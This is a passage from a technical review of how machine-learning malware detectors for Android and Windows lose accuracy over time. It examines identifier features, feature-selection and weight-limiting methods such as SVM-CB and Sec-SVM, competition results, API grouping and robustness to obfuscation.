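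Apps with identical features also cause sudden changes in performance that resemble drift. In January 2021, 348 of the 385 malicious apps had the same feature vector. Of five neural networks that differed only in their random starting values, two had an F1 of about 94% that month and three scored between 21% and 25%. Similarly, every model's performance dropped on API Graph in November 2015, when 190 of 488 malicious apps were identical.

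Even so, copies don't explain the long-term decline. Alam and colleagues found that the downward trend was clearer after they removed copies. However, a test without copies counts a malicious app that spreads as hundreds of copies the same as one that appears once, even though the first is a greater threat.

Studies that use features other than names found similar effects. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) found that 41% of the apps in CICMalDroid, another Android dataset, were duplicates with identical call graphs. Removing them lowered class-averaged F1 by up to 18.5% in relative terms. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) also reported lower scores for most detectors on a test set without near-identical apps. *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) showed how much a random split can mislead by choosing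 which similar apps to put in the test set. It concluded that a researcher could obtain almost any score this way for classifiers based on API calls or permissions.

### Shortcuts in Windows files

Detectors can also learn shortcuts other than names and addresses. Two recent studies found some in Windows program files, which have a different format from Android apps.

*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* examines two neural networks, MalConv and BBDNN, that read a file's raw bytes. Compilers leave unused space between the sections of a Windows file, and this padding has no effect on what the program does. The researchers used 210 malicious and 210 benign files to measure how much of each network's attribution fell on padding and how much on executable code.

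| Network | Files | Padding | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 25.7% | 53.9% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 9.1% | 51.1% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 40.8% | 48.0% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 11.2% | 55.3% |

Code had the largest share in every case, but padding also had a substantial share in benign files. The sample is small, and all the benign files came from a Windows 11 system folder, so the high figures may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its software. The networks also process only the first part of a long file (1 MB for MalConv and 100 KB for BBDNN), which affects how much code and padding their input contains.

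To study the effect of packing, Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, built six datasets of 8,792 Windows files, half of them malicious. All the malware was packed, and the share of benign files that were packed rose from zero in the first dataset to 100% in the last. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on five different samples of each dataset. They then used TRUSTEE, a tool that approximates a model with a small decision tree, to find the most important features, and inspected those features in the files by hand.

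With no packed benign files in the data, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string `QQSV`, which comes from a common sequence of compiler instructions. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files but in fewer than 400 of the packed malicious ones, because compression or encryption had usually removed it. When the researchers added packed benign files, the model relied instead on byte patterns from digital certificates, and it still did when every file was packed. XGBoost used the same kinds of feature. Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85% to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour, although accuracy was above 90%.

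Their judgment of certificates may be too harsh. A valid certificate identifies a file's publisher, and malware authors may find one hard to obtain, so it can be legitimate evidence that a file is benign. Padding and compiler traces have no such justification. These results make it doubtful that deleting names would force a model to learn behaviour, since it may find another shortcut. But neither study tested its models on later files, so the results don't show that these shortcuts make detectors less accurate over time.

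### How much of the loss can be assigned to identifiers

The evidence doesn't support a percentage. It does put some limits on the different ways in which identifiers could contribute.

New names missing from the detector's feature list probably account for little of the loss. Chen and colleagues found that an Android detector retrained every month did about as well with a fixed feature list as with an updated one. The result held with 10,000 or 50,000 features instead of 20,000, with a quarter of the training data, and with an SVM instead of a neural network. It also held for Windows files when the detector used only strings, such as the names of imported functions.

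*Fast & Furious* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, rebuilding both the feature extractor and the classifier whenever drift occurred worked better than updating the classifier alone. Chen and colleagues found one case where new features seemed to help, when a detector retrained on its own predictions instead of correct labels. For detectors with reliable labels, Chen and colleagues' evidence is stronger than that in *Fast & Furious*, because they isolated the effect of new features over seven years.

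The disappearance of old names could matter more. By the end of 2021, about 17,900 of the 20,000 strings on the fixed list no longer occurred in any app. Their average importance score was lower than that of the surviving strings (0.032, compared with 0.054), but because there were so many, they accounted for about five sixths of the total importance. That share overstates their effect on any single app, since most strings are rare. The researchers also don't say how many of the lost strings were names or addresses, though strings chosen by developers seem the most likely to disappear.

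Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors decline mainly because the distribution of existing features changes. Those changes include the disappearance of old names. Their experiment therefore shows that a retrained detector can work without new names, but it doesn't show that an unchanged detector loses little when old names disappear.

The results for detectors that don't use names suggest that identifiers are not the main cause of the loss. On Transcendent's 2017 apps, RAMDA's F1 fell by as much as DREBIN's, although MalScan's did not fall. In *McNdroid*, the features without component names aged about as badly as DREBIN's. These results show that a large loss can occur without names, but they don't prove that names contributed nothing to DREBIN's loss, because the other detectors may have weaknesses of their own.

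Changing identifiers probably caused some of the loss in recall, and Airpush is the most plausible example. New families caused more of it in the one dataset where researchers have traced the loss family by family. To measure the effect of changed identifiers directly, researchers could take later apps that a detector misses even though it was trained on their families, restore the old component names and addresses in those apps' feature vectors, and count how many the detector then catches. Daoudi and colleagues' renaming test did the reverse on a single app.

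## Does removing names and URLs improve detection?

If a detector depends too much on component names, an obvious remedy is to delete the names before training. Minnei and colleagues tested this with AndroZoo apps selected by the organisers of a public malware-detection competition. They trained a linear SVM on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and used 6,250 apps from the first quarter of 2020 to find which kinds of feature change most. They then tested the SVM on apps from the next nine quarters, up to June 2022. About one app in ten was malicious.

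### How quickly each kind of feature changes

Minnei and colleagues measured turnover, the share of the distinct features in a later set of apps that are absent from an earlier set. If E is the set of features in the earlier apps and L the set in the later ones, then

turnover = |L \ E| / |L|

where L \ E contains the features that are in L but not in E, and the bars count the members of a set. Suppose the earlier apps contain the features {a, b, c, d} and the later ones {c, d, g}. Only g is new, so turnover is one third. The disappearance of a and b makes no difference, because the measure counts only arrivals.

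The table compares the first quarter of 2020 with the training apps.

| Kind of feature | Turnover | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Activity names | 60% | 13,370 |
| Service names | 54% | 2,249 |
| Receiver names | 52% | 1,351 |
| Provider names | 47% | 903 |
| Intent filters | 46% | 1,704 |
| URLs and other network addresses | 34% | 10,113 |
| Requested permissions | 33% | 703 |
| API calls that require a permission | 0% | 307 |
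| Used permissions | 0% | 59 |
| Hardware components | 0% | 32 |
| Suspicious API calls | 0% | 25 |

Component names change fastest, as expected. The zeros for API calls don't show whether Android added new calls, because DREBIN extracts only the calls on its own fixed lists, and a call introduced later could not appear as a new feature.

Turnover also exaggerates how unfamiliar a typical new app is, because it counts each distinct string once, however many apps contain it. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) studied 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. Of the distinct strings in apps from July 2022 onwards, 85% did not occur in the 2021 training apps. Yet a list of 10,000 strings chosen from the 2021 apps covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in 2021 and 27% in the later period. Most of the new strings must therefore be rare.

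In Minnei and colleagues' data, benign apps had a larger share of new features than malware, although the share rose faster in malware. The researchers attribute the gap to benign apps being more varied, while malware authors often make small changes to existing malware. Sample size may also explain part of the gap. Each quarter had about nine times as many benign apps as malicious ones, and a larger sample picks up more strings that occur only once.

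### Training without component names

Minnei and colleagues then trained the SVM without the most unstable features. This version had similar precision to the full model, but its recall and F1 were lower in every quarter. They concluded that features defined by developers help the detector even though they change quickly.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the researchers removed only the names of activities, services, receivers and providers, according to the caption of the results graph. They kept URLs and intent filters, even though intent filters had almost the same turnover (46.2%) as provider names (46.6%). By the table's counts, network addresses made up 78% of the remaining features. That percentage is uncertain because the counts add up to only about 30,800, while *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports 1,461,078 features for the same competition's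 training data. Minnei and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Lower recall at the same precision also means fewer false alarms. A detector that catches 80 of 100 malicious apps with a precision of 0.9 raises about nine false alarms, while one that catches 60 at the same precision raises about seven. The SVM without names may therefore have had a stricter effective threshold as well as being worse at separating malware from benign apps, and lowering the threshold might have recovered some of the lost recall. Comparing the two models at the same false-positive rate would show how much.

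The choice of malware may also have made names more useful for detection. The dataset includes a malicious app only if the tool AVClass could assign it to a single family from its antivirus labels. This leaves out malware that fits no known family, which is probably less likely to share names with earlier apps. The result also comes from one linear model and one dataset, with roughly 600 malicious apps in most quarters, though it was the same in all nine quarters.

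### Why an unstable name can still be useful

A group of features can have high turnover even if some features in it are very stable. Suppose the apps in a later quarter contain 1,000 distinct activity names, of which 600 are new, so turnover is 60%. If each new name occurs in one app, but one old name occurs in 200 malicious apps, the old name is still valuable evidence. Deleting all activity names discards it along with the 600 new names, which the detector would have ignored anyway because they aren't in its vocabulary.

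Any benefit from deletion has to come from retraining. An SVM that has no names to use puts more weight on permissions, API calls and whatever else remains, and may then catch more malware whose names have changed. Take the detector from the earlier example, which catches 98% of malicious apps with a known name and 50% of the rest. Suppose that a version trained without names catches 70% of both. If q is the share of malware with a known name, the original detector has higher recall as long as

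0.98 × q + 0.50 × (1 − q) > 0.70

which is true when q is above about 0.42. At q = 0.8, removing the names lowers recall from 88.4% to 70%. The original detector does have the fault that removal is meant to cure, since it misses half of all renamed malware, but renamed malware is still uncommon. At q = 0.2, removal raises recall from 59.6% to 70%.

If malware authors keep abandoning old names, a detector trained without names should eventually outperform the original. In Minnei and colleagues' test, it had not done so two and a half years after the date of the last training app. Either enough malware still used names seen in training, or the SVM had too little other information to use.

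Deleting component names can also remove useful information, because DREBIN's other features are coarse. A legitimate messaging app and a malicious app that sends premium texts may both request `SEND_SMS` and call `sendTextMessage()`. If they differ only in their component names, deleting the names gives them identical vectors, so no classifier can tell them apart. Such collisions are plausible in Minnei and colleagues' feature set, which includes only 332 API calls. The researchers suggest giving unstable features less weight instead of deleting them, as *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) proposes.

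### Replacing names with more API calls

Deleting names might hurt detection less if better features replaced them. *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection* (Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues, 2023) compared many types of feature on 62,000 benign and 62,000 malicious apps, mostly from 2019 to 2021. It used ten-fold cross-validation, so the split was not time-ordered. The table shows its results with an SVM.

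| Features | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
| API calls | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.957 |
| Permissions and API calls | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| DREBIN's eight sets | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.949 |

A detector using permissions and API calls, without component names or web addresses, did as well as one using DREBIN's full feature set. A random split ought to favour detectors that use names, so this is good evidence that a detector can accurately classify apps from the same period as its training data without identifiers.

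Muzaffar and colleagues' detector, however, differed from DREBIN in more than the missing names. Its API features covered all 134,207 calls in the version of Android's development kit they used, while DREBIN has a few hundred. This may be why they lost no performance without names and Minnei and colleagues did. The source of the apps may also have helped every detector in the comparison, since the benign apps came from three app stores and much of the malware came from VirusShare.

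With random forests, accuracy was 0.949 for permissions, 0.968 for 6,443 selected API calls, and 0.973 for sequences of five code instructions. When the researchers cut DREBIN's feature set from 600,000 features to between 25,000 and 35,000, accuracy fell from 0.956 to about 0.89, whereas Kan and colleagues lost little by keeping the 10,000 features with the largest weights.

### Tests on later apps

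API calls may be less useful on later apps than Muzaffar and colleagues' results suggest. *ActDroid* (2024) tested detectors that keep learning as new apps arrive. When labels arrived late, so that the detectors had to judge apps newer than any they had learned from, static API calls went from the best type of feature to one of the worst. Permissions still worked fairly well. *ActDroid* suggests this is because permissions are few and describe what an app does at a high level, while API calls change more often as Android changes and malware authors respond to detection.

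API calls can change in this way even when their turnover is zero, because a call may stay on the list while the share of apps that use it changes or its relation to the label reverses. *McNdroid* measured the first kind of change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Features from call graphs moved furthest from their 2013 values, with the statistic rising from 0.0006 to 0.1405 by 2025. But the statistic is a poor way to compare these features with component names, because for a yes-or-no feature it equals the difference between the shares of apps that have the feature in the two periods. A name found in 1% of apps therefore scores only 0.01 if it disappears completely.

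*Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) gives an extreme example of the second kind. In one experiment, DREBIN was trained on malware from after 2018 and benign apps from before 2012. It learned to treat `getDeviceId()`, normally a sign of malware, as a sign of a benign app. Features that Android had added over the years were among the ten most important for 92% of the malicious test apps, but for only 9% of the benign ones. DREBIN had largely learned to tell new apps from old ones. Removing component names would not have prevented this, because Android defines these features.

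Detectors that don't use names don't reliably do better on later apps either, as *McNdroid*'s results for call-graph features showed. *From Signals to Behaviors* (2026) compared DREBIN with MalScan, which relies on sensitive API calls.

| Test | DREBIN | MalScan |
|---|---|---|
| Later apps: malware missed | 27.3% | 49.3% |
| Later apps: benign apps flagged | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Diverse malware families: malware missed | 25.2% | 39.3% |
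| Benign apps with sensitive privileges: apps flagged | 65.2% | 60.0% |

On later apps, DREBIN missed much less malware and also raised fewer false alarms, so a different threshold can't explain its advantage. The comparison can't isolate what the names contribute, because the two detectors also differ in their other features and in how they classify. Relying on sensitive API calls and permissions may cause false alarms, since legitimate apps use them too. In the last row, both detectors flagged most of the benign apps that did.

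Removing identifiers didn't improve detection on later apps in any of these comparisons. Only Minnei and colleagues removed a group of names while keeping the classifier the same, and they didn't test removing URLs. A fuller experiment would train the same model on all features, then without component names, without URLs, and without either, and compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Reading new names instead of deleting them

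Herzog and colleagues took the opposite approach and let a detector use every string, including those absent from its training data. Their detector passes each string through a text encoder, which converts text into a list of numbers so that similar strings get similar numbers. A small neural network processes each string's numbers separately. The detector then keeps the highest value in each position across all the app's strings and uses the resulting list to classify the app. If a malware author renames `UpdateService` to `UpdateService2`, the new name can still count as evidence.

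The researchers trained several versions of the detector on apps from 2021. Each month they added labels for the 400 new apps with the least certain predictions, and they measured F1 from July 2022 to December 2024.

| Strings available to the detector | How it represents them | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from 2021 | One position per string | 45.7% |
| 10,000 from 2021 | Text encoder | 42.9% |
| All, including new ones | Text encoder | 48.1% |

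With the text encoder, access to all strings raised F1 by 5.2 points, but the result was only 2.4 points above the better of the two fixed-list versions. The encoder was an OpenAI model released in January 2024, during the test period, so its training data could in principle have included information about later apps. However, three encoders that predate all the apps did at least as well, with F1 scores of up to 49.1%, and one of them simply breaks strings into short runs of characters.

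The improvement may come from having more strings rather than new ones. Herzog and colleagues also built a version in which an additional string can never lower an app's malware score. Its F1 was 35.0% with 10,000 strings from the training period, 38.6% with 100,000, and 38.4% with all strings, old and new. A longer fixed list therefore worked as well as an unlimited one, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a retrained detector gains little from new strings. Herzog and colleagues did not test a version without names, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from names and how much from other strings missing from the 10,000-string list.

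## Which feature-selection and weighting methods favour stable features?

Minnei and colleagues deleted all component names, including the useful ones. A more selective approach is to judge each feature separately and drop or down-weight only those unlikely to last. This requires a measure of stability, a term researchers use in two senses.

### Two meanings of stability

Selection stability is how consistently a method picks the same features from different samples of the same data. Temporal stability is how well a feature keeps its relation to the label in later data. A method with high selection stability can still pick features with low temporal stability.

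Suppose a collection from 2019 has 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign apps. One service name occurs in 300 of the malicious apps and in no benign ones. A researcher draws many random samples from the collection and ranks the features in each. About 30% of the malware in every sample has the name, so the name ranks near the top every time. By 2021 the malware's author has renamed the service, so the old name is useless. Comparing the samples could not have revealed this, because they all came from 2019.

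In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) drew ten random training sets of 30,000 apps from the original DREBIN collection. From each set, they selected the 10,000 features whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps. All ten lists were the same, which is surprising, since only a few apps should separate the features near the cut-off, so the lists should vary between samples. Most of the selected features were identifiers, with 3,777 network addresses and 2,542 component names. The selection of these identifiers in every run shows that they were informative throughout that collection, but not that malware authors would keep using them.

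*McNdroid* directly measures how features change over time within each malware family, by comparing every feature's distribution between years and averaging the differences. By this measure, static features were highly stable in the 20 largest families, while call-graph features were the least stable. But the average can hide important changes. If a family replaces ten names and the rest of the 2,390 static features stay the same, its score barely changes, even if a detector relied on those ten names. The measure also covers only malware, so it misses a feature that becomes less useful for detection because benign apps adopt it.

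### Rankings that ignore dates

*MH-FSF* (Rocha, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) lists information gain, the chi-square test, principal component analysis, term weighting and recursive elimination as the most common selection methods in comparative studies of Android malware. In their standard forms, none of these methods uses an app's date.

Information gain depends on how many malicious and benign apps have the feature and how many lack it. In the 2019 example, the service name has a gain of 0.106 bits. A permission that 600 malicious and 1,800 benign apps request has a gain of 0.048 bits, so the name ranks higher.

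Adding older data doesn't help if the researcher pools it. In the earlier example, an API call occurs in 500 of 1,000 malicious apps in each of two years, and a service name occurs in 900 in the first year and 100 in the second. Suppose neither feature occurs in any of 1,000 benign apps from each year.

| Feature | Gain, both years pooled | Gain, first year | Gain, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
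| API call | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Service name | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

The two features have the same pooled gain. They also have the same variance, because the variance of a yes-or-no feature is p(1 − p), where p is the share of apps that have it, and both features occur in a quarter of the apps. Variance doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't show whether a feature predicts malware.

Ranking features by their lowest yearly gain would put the API call well above the name. This requires reliable dates and enough malware from each year, and it works only if the name starts to decline before the training data end. No statistic computed from two years of apps can single out a name that was equally common in both years and disappeared in the third.

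### Selecting the same features every time

Haneef, Singh and Kumar (2026), in *CAFE-GB*, set out to improve selection stability. Their method divides the training data into overlapping chunks of 15,000 samples and trains a model built from decision trees on each chunk. It then adds up the importance that each feature receives:

I(j) = Σ S_i(j), over all chunks i

where S_i(j) is the importance of feature j in chunk i. The features with the highest totals form the final selection.

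Haneef and colleagues selected 100 of 9,503 features using about 400,000 Android apps. The selected features gave 97.91% accuracy, compared with 97.95% for the full set. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the resulting lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.948 (identical lists score 1), so about 97 of the 100 features matched. On 134,435 Windows files, the similarity was 0.992.

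These results are weaker evidence of stability than they look. The researchers seem to have used the same training data for every seed, in which case the similarity mostly shows how much the results vary with randomness in training, not with the choice of apps. They also write that summing the scores suppresses features that matter only in some chunks, but a sum doesn't do this. A feature with an importance of 10 in one chunk and 0 in the other nine gets the same total as a feature with an importance of 1 in all ten.

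Their test for lost accuracy has a similar weakness. They found no statistically significant loss, but with five paired runs their test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, so no loss could have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. On the Windows files the p-value was exactly 0.0625 for every measure, which means that the full feature set did slightly better in all five runs.

CAFE-GB relies on future apps resembling the training apps. Haneef and colleagues split their data at random and acknowledge that they did not address drift. They label the features only by number, so a reader can't check whether the 100 Android features include names or addresses. If the chunks were in date order and CAFE-GB used each feature's lowest importance in any chunk instead of the sum, it would at least favour features that had been useful throughout the training period.

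### Limiting the weights of features in decline

*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, which Angioni, Demetrio, Pintor and Biggio presented at an Italian cybersecurity conference in 2022, does use dates. It starts from the observation that a linear detector loses recall when the average score of malware falls towards the threshold. In month t, that average is

b + Σ w_j p_j(t)

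where b is the bias, w_j is the weight of feature j, and p_j(t) is the share of that month's malicious apps that have the feature. If the share changes by m_j per month, the feature changes the average score by

δ_j = w_j × m_j

per month. Angioni and colleagues call this product the feature's T-stability. It is negative for two kinds of feature: signs of malware that are disappearing from malware, and signs of benign apps that are becoming more common in malware.

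To estimate m_j, the researchers group the malicious training apps by month, calculate the share of apps with the feature in each month, and fit a straight line through these shares. The slope of the line is m_j. The weights come from an ordinary SVM trained on the same apps. The table lists four of the features the researchers found unstable.

| Feature | Weight | Change in share per month (percentage points) | T-stability |
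|---|---|---|---|
| Intent `PACKAGE_ADDED` | 0.703 | −3.19 | −0.0224 |
| Address `www.google.com` | −0.437 | +4.88 | −0.0213 |
| Intent `USER_PRESENT` | 0.803 | −2.63 | −0.0212 |
| Activity `com_feiwoone_coverscreen_SA` | 1.142 | −0.88 | −0.0100 |

The activity name has the largest weight of the four but lowers the average score the least, because the share of malware that contains it changes slowly. Of the 20 unstable features that the paper lists, 12 are component names or web addresses, and these account for about half of the decline in score from all 20. Four of the five most harmful features are intents that Android defines. Deleting identifiers would therefore have left much of the decline.

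Angioni and colleagues then train a second SVM, called SVM-CB for "custom bounds", which may give only small weights to the 100 features with the most negative T-stability. It minimises

Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)), subject to |w_j| < r for those 100 features

where r is the limit and the sum is the ordinary SVM's penalty for errors. Training starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them in 2,000 small steps. After each step, the program cuts any restricted weight that exceeds r back to the limit.

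The researchers used the apps and time-ordered split from *TESSERACT*, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016, with 465,608 features. They left out the last two months because those had too few apps.

| Model | Recall at the start | Recall later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 76.4% | 28.8% in month 16, 45.3% in month 21 |
| SVM-CB, r = 0.8 | 69.4% | 43.2% in month 22 |
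| SVM-CB, r = 0.2 | Below 70% | Mostly 50% to 60%, then 35.8% near the end |

With the stricter limit, recall was lower at first but much steadier for most of the two years. This advantage seems to have disappeared by the end, when the ordinary SVM had partly recovered. A different threshold doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers compared the models only at false-positive rates of up to 5%, the ordinary SVM was best at the start and worst from about the tenth month.

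It is less clear that the limits produced the improvement. SVM-CB also drops the ordinary SVM's penalty on large weights and uses a different training procedure. Only two of the 20 features listed for the ordinary SVM had weights above 0.8, so a limit of 0.8 should have changed little, yet recall at the start fell by seven points. Training a model the same way as SVM-CB but without the limits would show how much they contribute.

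T-stability also works only if trends from the training period continue. A service name that was equally common throughout 2014 and vanished in January 2015 would have a slope of zero and keep its full weight. The method misses rare names too. If a name occurs in 1% of malware and disappears steadily over a year, its slope is about −0.0008, so even with a weight of 1 its T-stability is far smaller than that of any feature in the table. Angioni and colleagues note that they chose the limits by hand and that the method applies only to linear detectors. Zheng and colleagues later used it as one of the baselines for their own training method.

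### Limiting every weight

Sec-SVM, which Demontis and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits all the weights and ignores dates. They designed it to resist deliberate evasion, in which an attacker changes a few features of a malicious app so that the detector passes it. For a linear detector, changing K features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest weights in absolute value. Attackers therefore have the most work to do when the evidence is spread evenly over many features. Sec-SVM minimises the ordinary SVM objective with one added condition,

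lower limit ≤ w_j ≤ upper limit, for every feature j

In the earlier example, renaming one activity hid an app that had scored +1.2. If no weight can exceed 0.1, an attacker would have to remove at least 12 features to hide an app with the same score.

On random splits of the 2010–2012 data, Sec-SVM detected slightly less unmodified malware than an ordinary SVM. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report how well it resisted attacks in a 2025 competition, where each attack could change up to 25 or 100 features per app.

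| Detector | Recall, no attack | Recall, 25 changes | Recall, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| SVM-CB, r = 0.2 | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% |

Sec-SVM clearly made evasion harder, although the attacks still succeeded against most of the malware.

An attacker with a limited number of changes picks the features with the largest weights, but in ordinary drift, an author who rewrites an app may change dozens of features at once, whatever their weights. Limiting each weight gives little protection if all the features change together. It can also make malware with few known features harder to detect. With a bias of −1 and a limit of 0.1, an app with five known features can't score above −0.5, however strongly those features indicate malware.

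Demontis and colleagues used the same pair of limits for every feature in their experiments, so they restricted a permission that malware needs as much as a name that the malware's author can change. Their formulation allows different limits for different kinds of feature, so a researcher could restrict only names and addresses.

### The 2025 competition

A competition organised by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues tested SVM-CB and Sec-SVM on the same later apps. The organisers include three of the researchers behind Sec-SVM and SVM-CB. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* describes three tracks, two for resistance to attacks and a third for performance over time. In the third track, entrants trained their detectors on the same 75,000 apps as Minnei and colleagues and were tested on four rounds of apps from 2020 to 2022. The ranking used AUT, calculated from F1. Pulido-Cortázar and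 colleagues, who entered a system of neural networks called DeepTrust, report the results.

| Entry | AUT (F1) |
|---|---|
| DREBIN, as a baseline | 0.793 |
| DeepTrust | 0.782 |
| Sec-SVM, as a baseline | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB, r = 0.2 | 0.760 |
| SVM-CB, r = 0.8 | 0.759 |
| DREBIN with feature selection | 0.687 |
| C-PCT, a neural network updated in stages | 0.616 |

Unmodified DREBIN came first, so neither SVM-CB nor Sec-SVM improved average performance by limiting weights. SVM-CB limits the weights of 100 unstable features of any kind, and Sec-SVM limits the weights of all features. No entry is described as specifically removing or down-weighting identifiers. The entry with feature selection scored 0.105 below the baseline, but the results don't list the features it dropped, so its score isn't evidence about deleting names.

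Changing SVM-CB's limit from 0.8 to 0.2 made almost no difference to its AUT, and in the first track the two versions had identical recall without an attack and at every level of attack. This strengthens the suspicion that SVM-CB differs from DREBIN mainly because of how it is trained.

AUT is also a poor test of SVM-CB because it averages performance over time, and SVM-CB should lose some performance early in exchange for a slower decline. Scores for each round would show whether it declined more slowly. DREBIN's high average also suggests that its performance fell much less on these apps than on those in *TESSERACT*, which left less room for a more stable model to do better.

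### Grouping features that mean the same thing

A detector can merge a feature that may disappear with its likely replacements instead of dropping it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers*, did this for API calls with a system called APIGraph. They had observed that new versions of malware often keep the same malicious behaviour but use different calls with equivalent meanings. APIGraph uses Android's official documentation to work out how calls are related, then groups those with similar meanings.

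Android, for example, has one call for sending a short text message, `sendTextMessage()`, and another for sending a long message in parts, `sendMultipartTextMessage()`. If malware switches from the first to the second, a detector with a separate feature for each loses evidence it had learned to use. If the detector instead has one feature for the group, set to 1 whenever an app contains either call, that feature stays at 1 after the switch.

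Zhang and colleagues found that grouping slowed the ageing of existing detectors and reduced how many new apps analysts had to label. *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022) extended the work to five detectors across Android and Windows and to nearly 340,000 samples.

Grouping calls helps only if the new call belongs to the same group as the old one. It can't help with malware that does something new, or with calls that a packer hides from static analysis. A group that is too broad can also merge a call used mostly by malware with one used mostly by benign apps, which removes a difference the detector could have learned.

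Component names have no direct equivalent of APIGraph, because no documentation explains what `com.example.game.UpdateService` does or which other names mean the same thing. The text encoder that Herzog and colleagues tested is the nearest substitute, but it compares the text of names, not the code they refer to, so it gets no useful information from a name that a malware author chose at random.

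### Features that survive obfuscation

Obfuscation tools change an app's code or names without changing its behaviour, so they can show which features depend on details that a malware author can easily alter. In *Light up that Droid!*, Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues (2025) ran three such tools on thousands of apps and kept the 4,749 benign and 4,067 malicious ones that at least one tool could obfuscate. They compared seven types of feature before and after five kinds of change, such as renaming, encryption and calling functions through reflection. They also trained a random forest on each type of feature from unmodified apps and measured the overlap between its predictions for the original and obfuscated apps, where 1 means the predictions were identical.

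Renaming is the most relevant change here. It worked with two of the tools, ObfuscAPK and AAMO.

| Feature type | Unchanged, ObfuscAPK | Unchanged, AAMO | Overlap of verdicts, ObfuscAPK | Overlap of verdicts, AAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 97.2% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Components | 21.9% | 99.9% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| API functions | 48.0% | 71.7% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Other strings | 99.5% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

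ObfuscAPK changed most of the component features, which here also include hardware components and intent filters, and the overlap of verdicts fell to about half. This extends Daoudi and colleagues' renaming test from one app to thousands, though this model had no permission or API-call features that could have offset the changes. AAMO left almost all component names unchanged, so the perfect overlap with that tool doesn't show that the names are robust.

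Turnover, which counts how many features change, is a poor guide to how badly obfuscation will affect a detector. ObfuscAPK altered more than half of the API features, partly because the researchers' extraction also picked up names from developers' own code, but the verdicts were unaffected, evidently because the model relied on other features. About 90% of the features that describe an app's files, such as their types and sizes, survived renaming with ObfuscAPK, yet the overlap of verdicts was only 0.03.

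Molina-Coronado and colleagues then built a detector from the types of feature that scored at least 0.85 both for accuracy on unmodified apps and for average overlap of verdicts. Permissions, API functions and strings qualified. Components had an average overlap of 0.96, because most kinds of obfuscation don't change names, but their accuracy was too low. The strings include web addresses, so the detector still uses some identifiers. Renaming doesn't change these addresses, but encryption does, and it left less than 3% of the strings unchanged.

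The final detector is a random forest with 4,683 features. The table compares it with DREBIN and with a version that also uses components and short sequences of code instructions.

| Detector | Recall, original apps | Recall, obfuscated apps | Benign apps flagged, original | Benign apps flagged, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, API functions and strings | 92.0% | 88.9% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
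| The same, plus components and instructions | 92.3% | 88.9% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| DREBIN | 91.4% | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |

Adding components and instructions barely changed recall and slightly increased false alarms. DREBIN lost only 3.8 points of recall on obfuscated apps, but that figure combines all five kinds of change, so it probably understates the effect of renaming alone.

The selection also depends on whether malware authors use techniques like those in the study. The researchers applied each kind of obfuscation separately. They did not test packing, which can hide most of an app's code, or test the detector on later apps. A feature that survives obfuscation may still lose its value when malware changes what it does, or when benign apps start to use the same permissions and calls.

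## Can a different way of training, or regular retraining, do better?

Researchers can change the training objective instead of removing features or limiting their weights. Zheng, Yang and colleagues do this in *Learning Temporal Invariance in Android Malware Detectors* (2025) with TIF, a training method that penalises a detector for relying on patterns that hold in some months but not in others. They have since revised the paper, and *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* accepted it in 2026.

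### Stable, discriminative and invariant features

Zheng and colleagues start from a feature's active ratio, r(f, S), which is the share of apps in a set S that have feature f. They call a feature stable if

|r(f, S′) − r(f, S)| ≤ ε

for every subset S′ of at least n₀ apps, where ε is a small tolerance. A feature is discriminative if its ratio in malware differs from its ratio in benign apps by at least a threshold δ. A temporally invariant feature meets both conditions as time passes.

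The two conditions conflict if taken literally. Malicious and benign apps are both subsets of all apps, so a stable feature's ratio in each class must be within ε of its overall ratio, and the ratios in the two classes can differ by at most 2ε. The definitions work better if S contains apps of one class and each subset contains the apps from one period of time. The table uses this reading with invented figures, setting ε to 5 percentage points and δ to 20, with the same amount of malware in each year.

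| Feature | Malware, first year | Malware, second year | Benign apps, both years | Stable | Discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission `SEND_SMS` | 42% | 38% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Service name from a large family | 45% | 5% | 0% | No | Yes |
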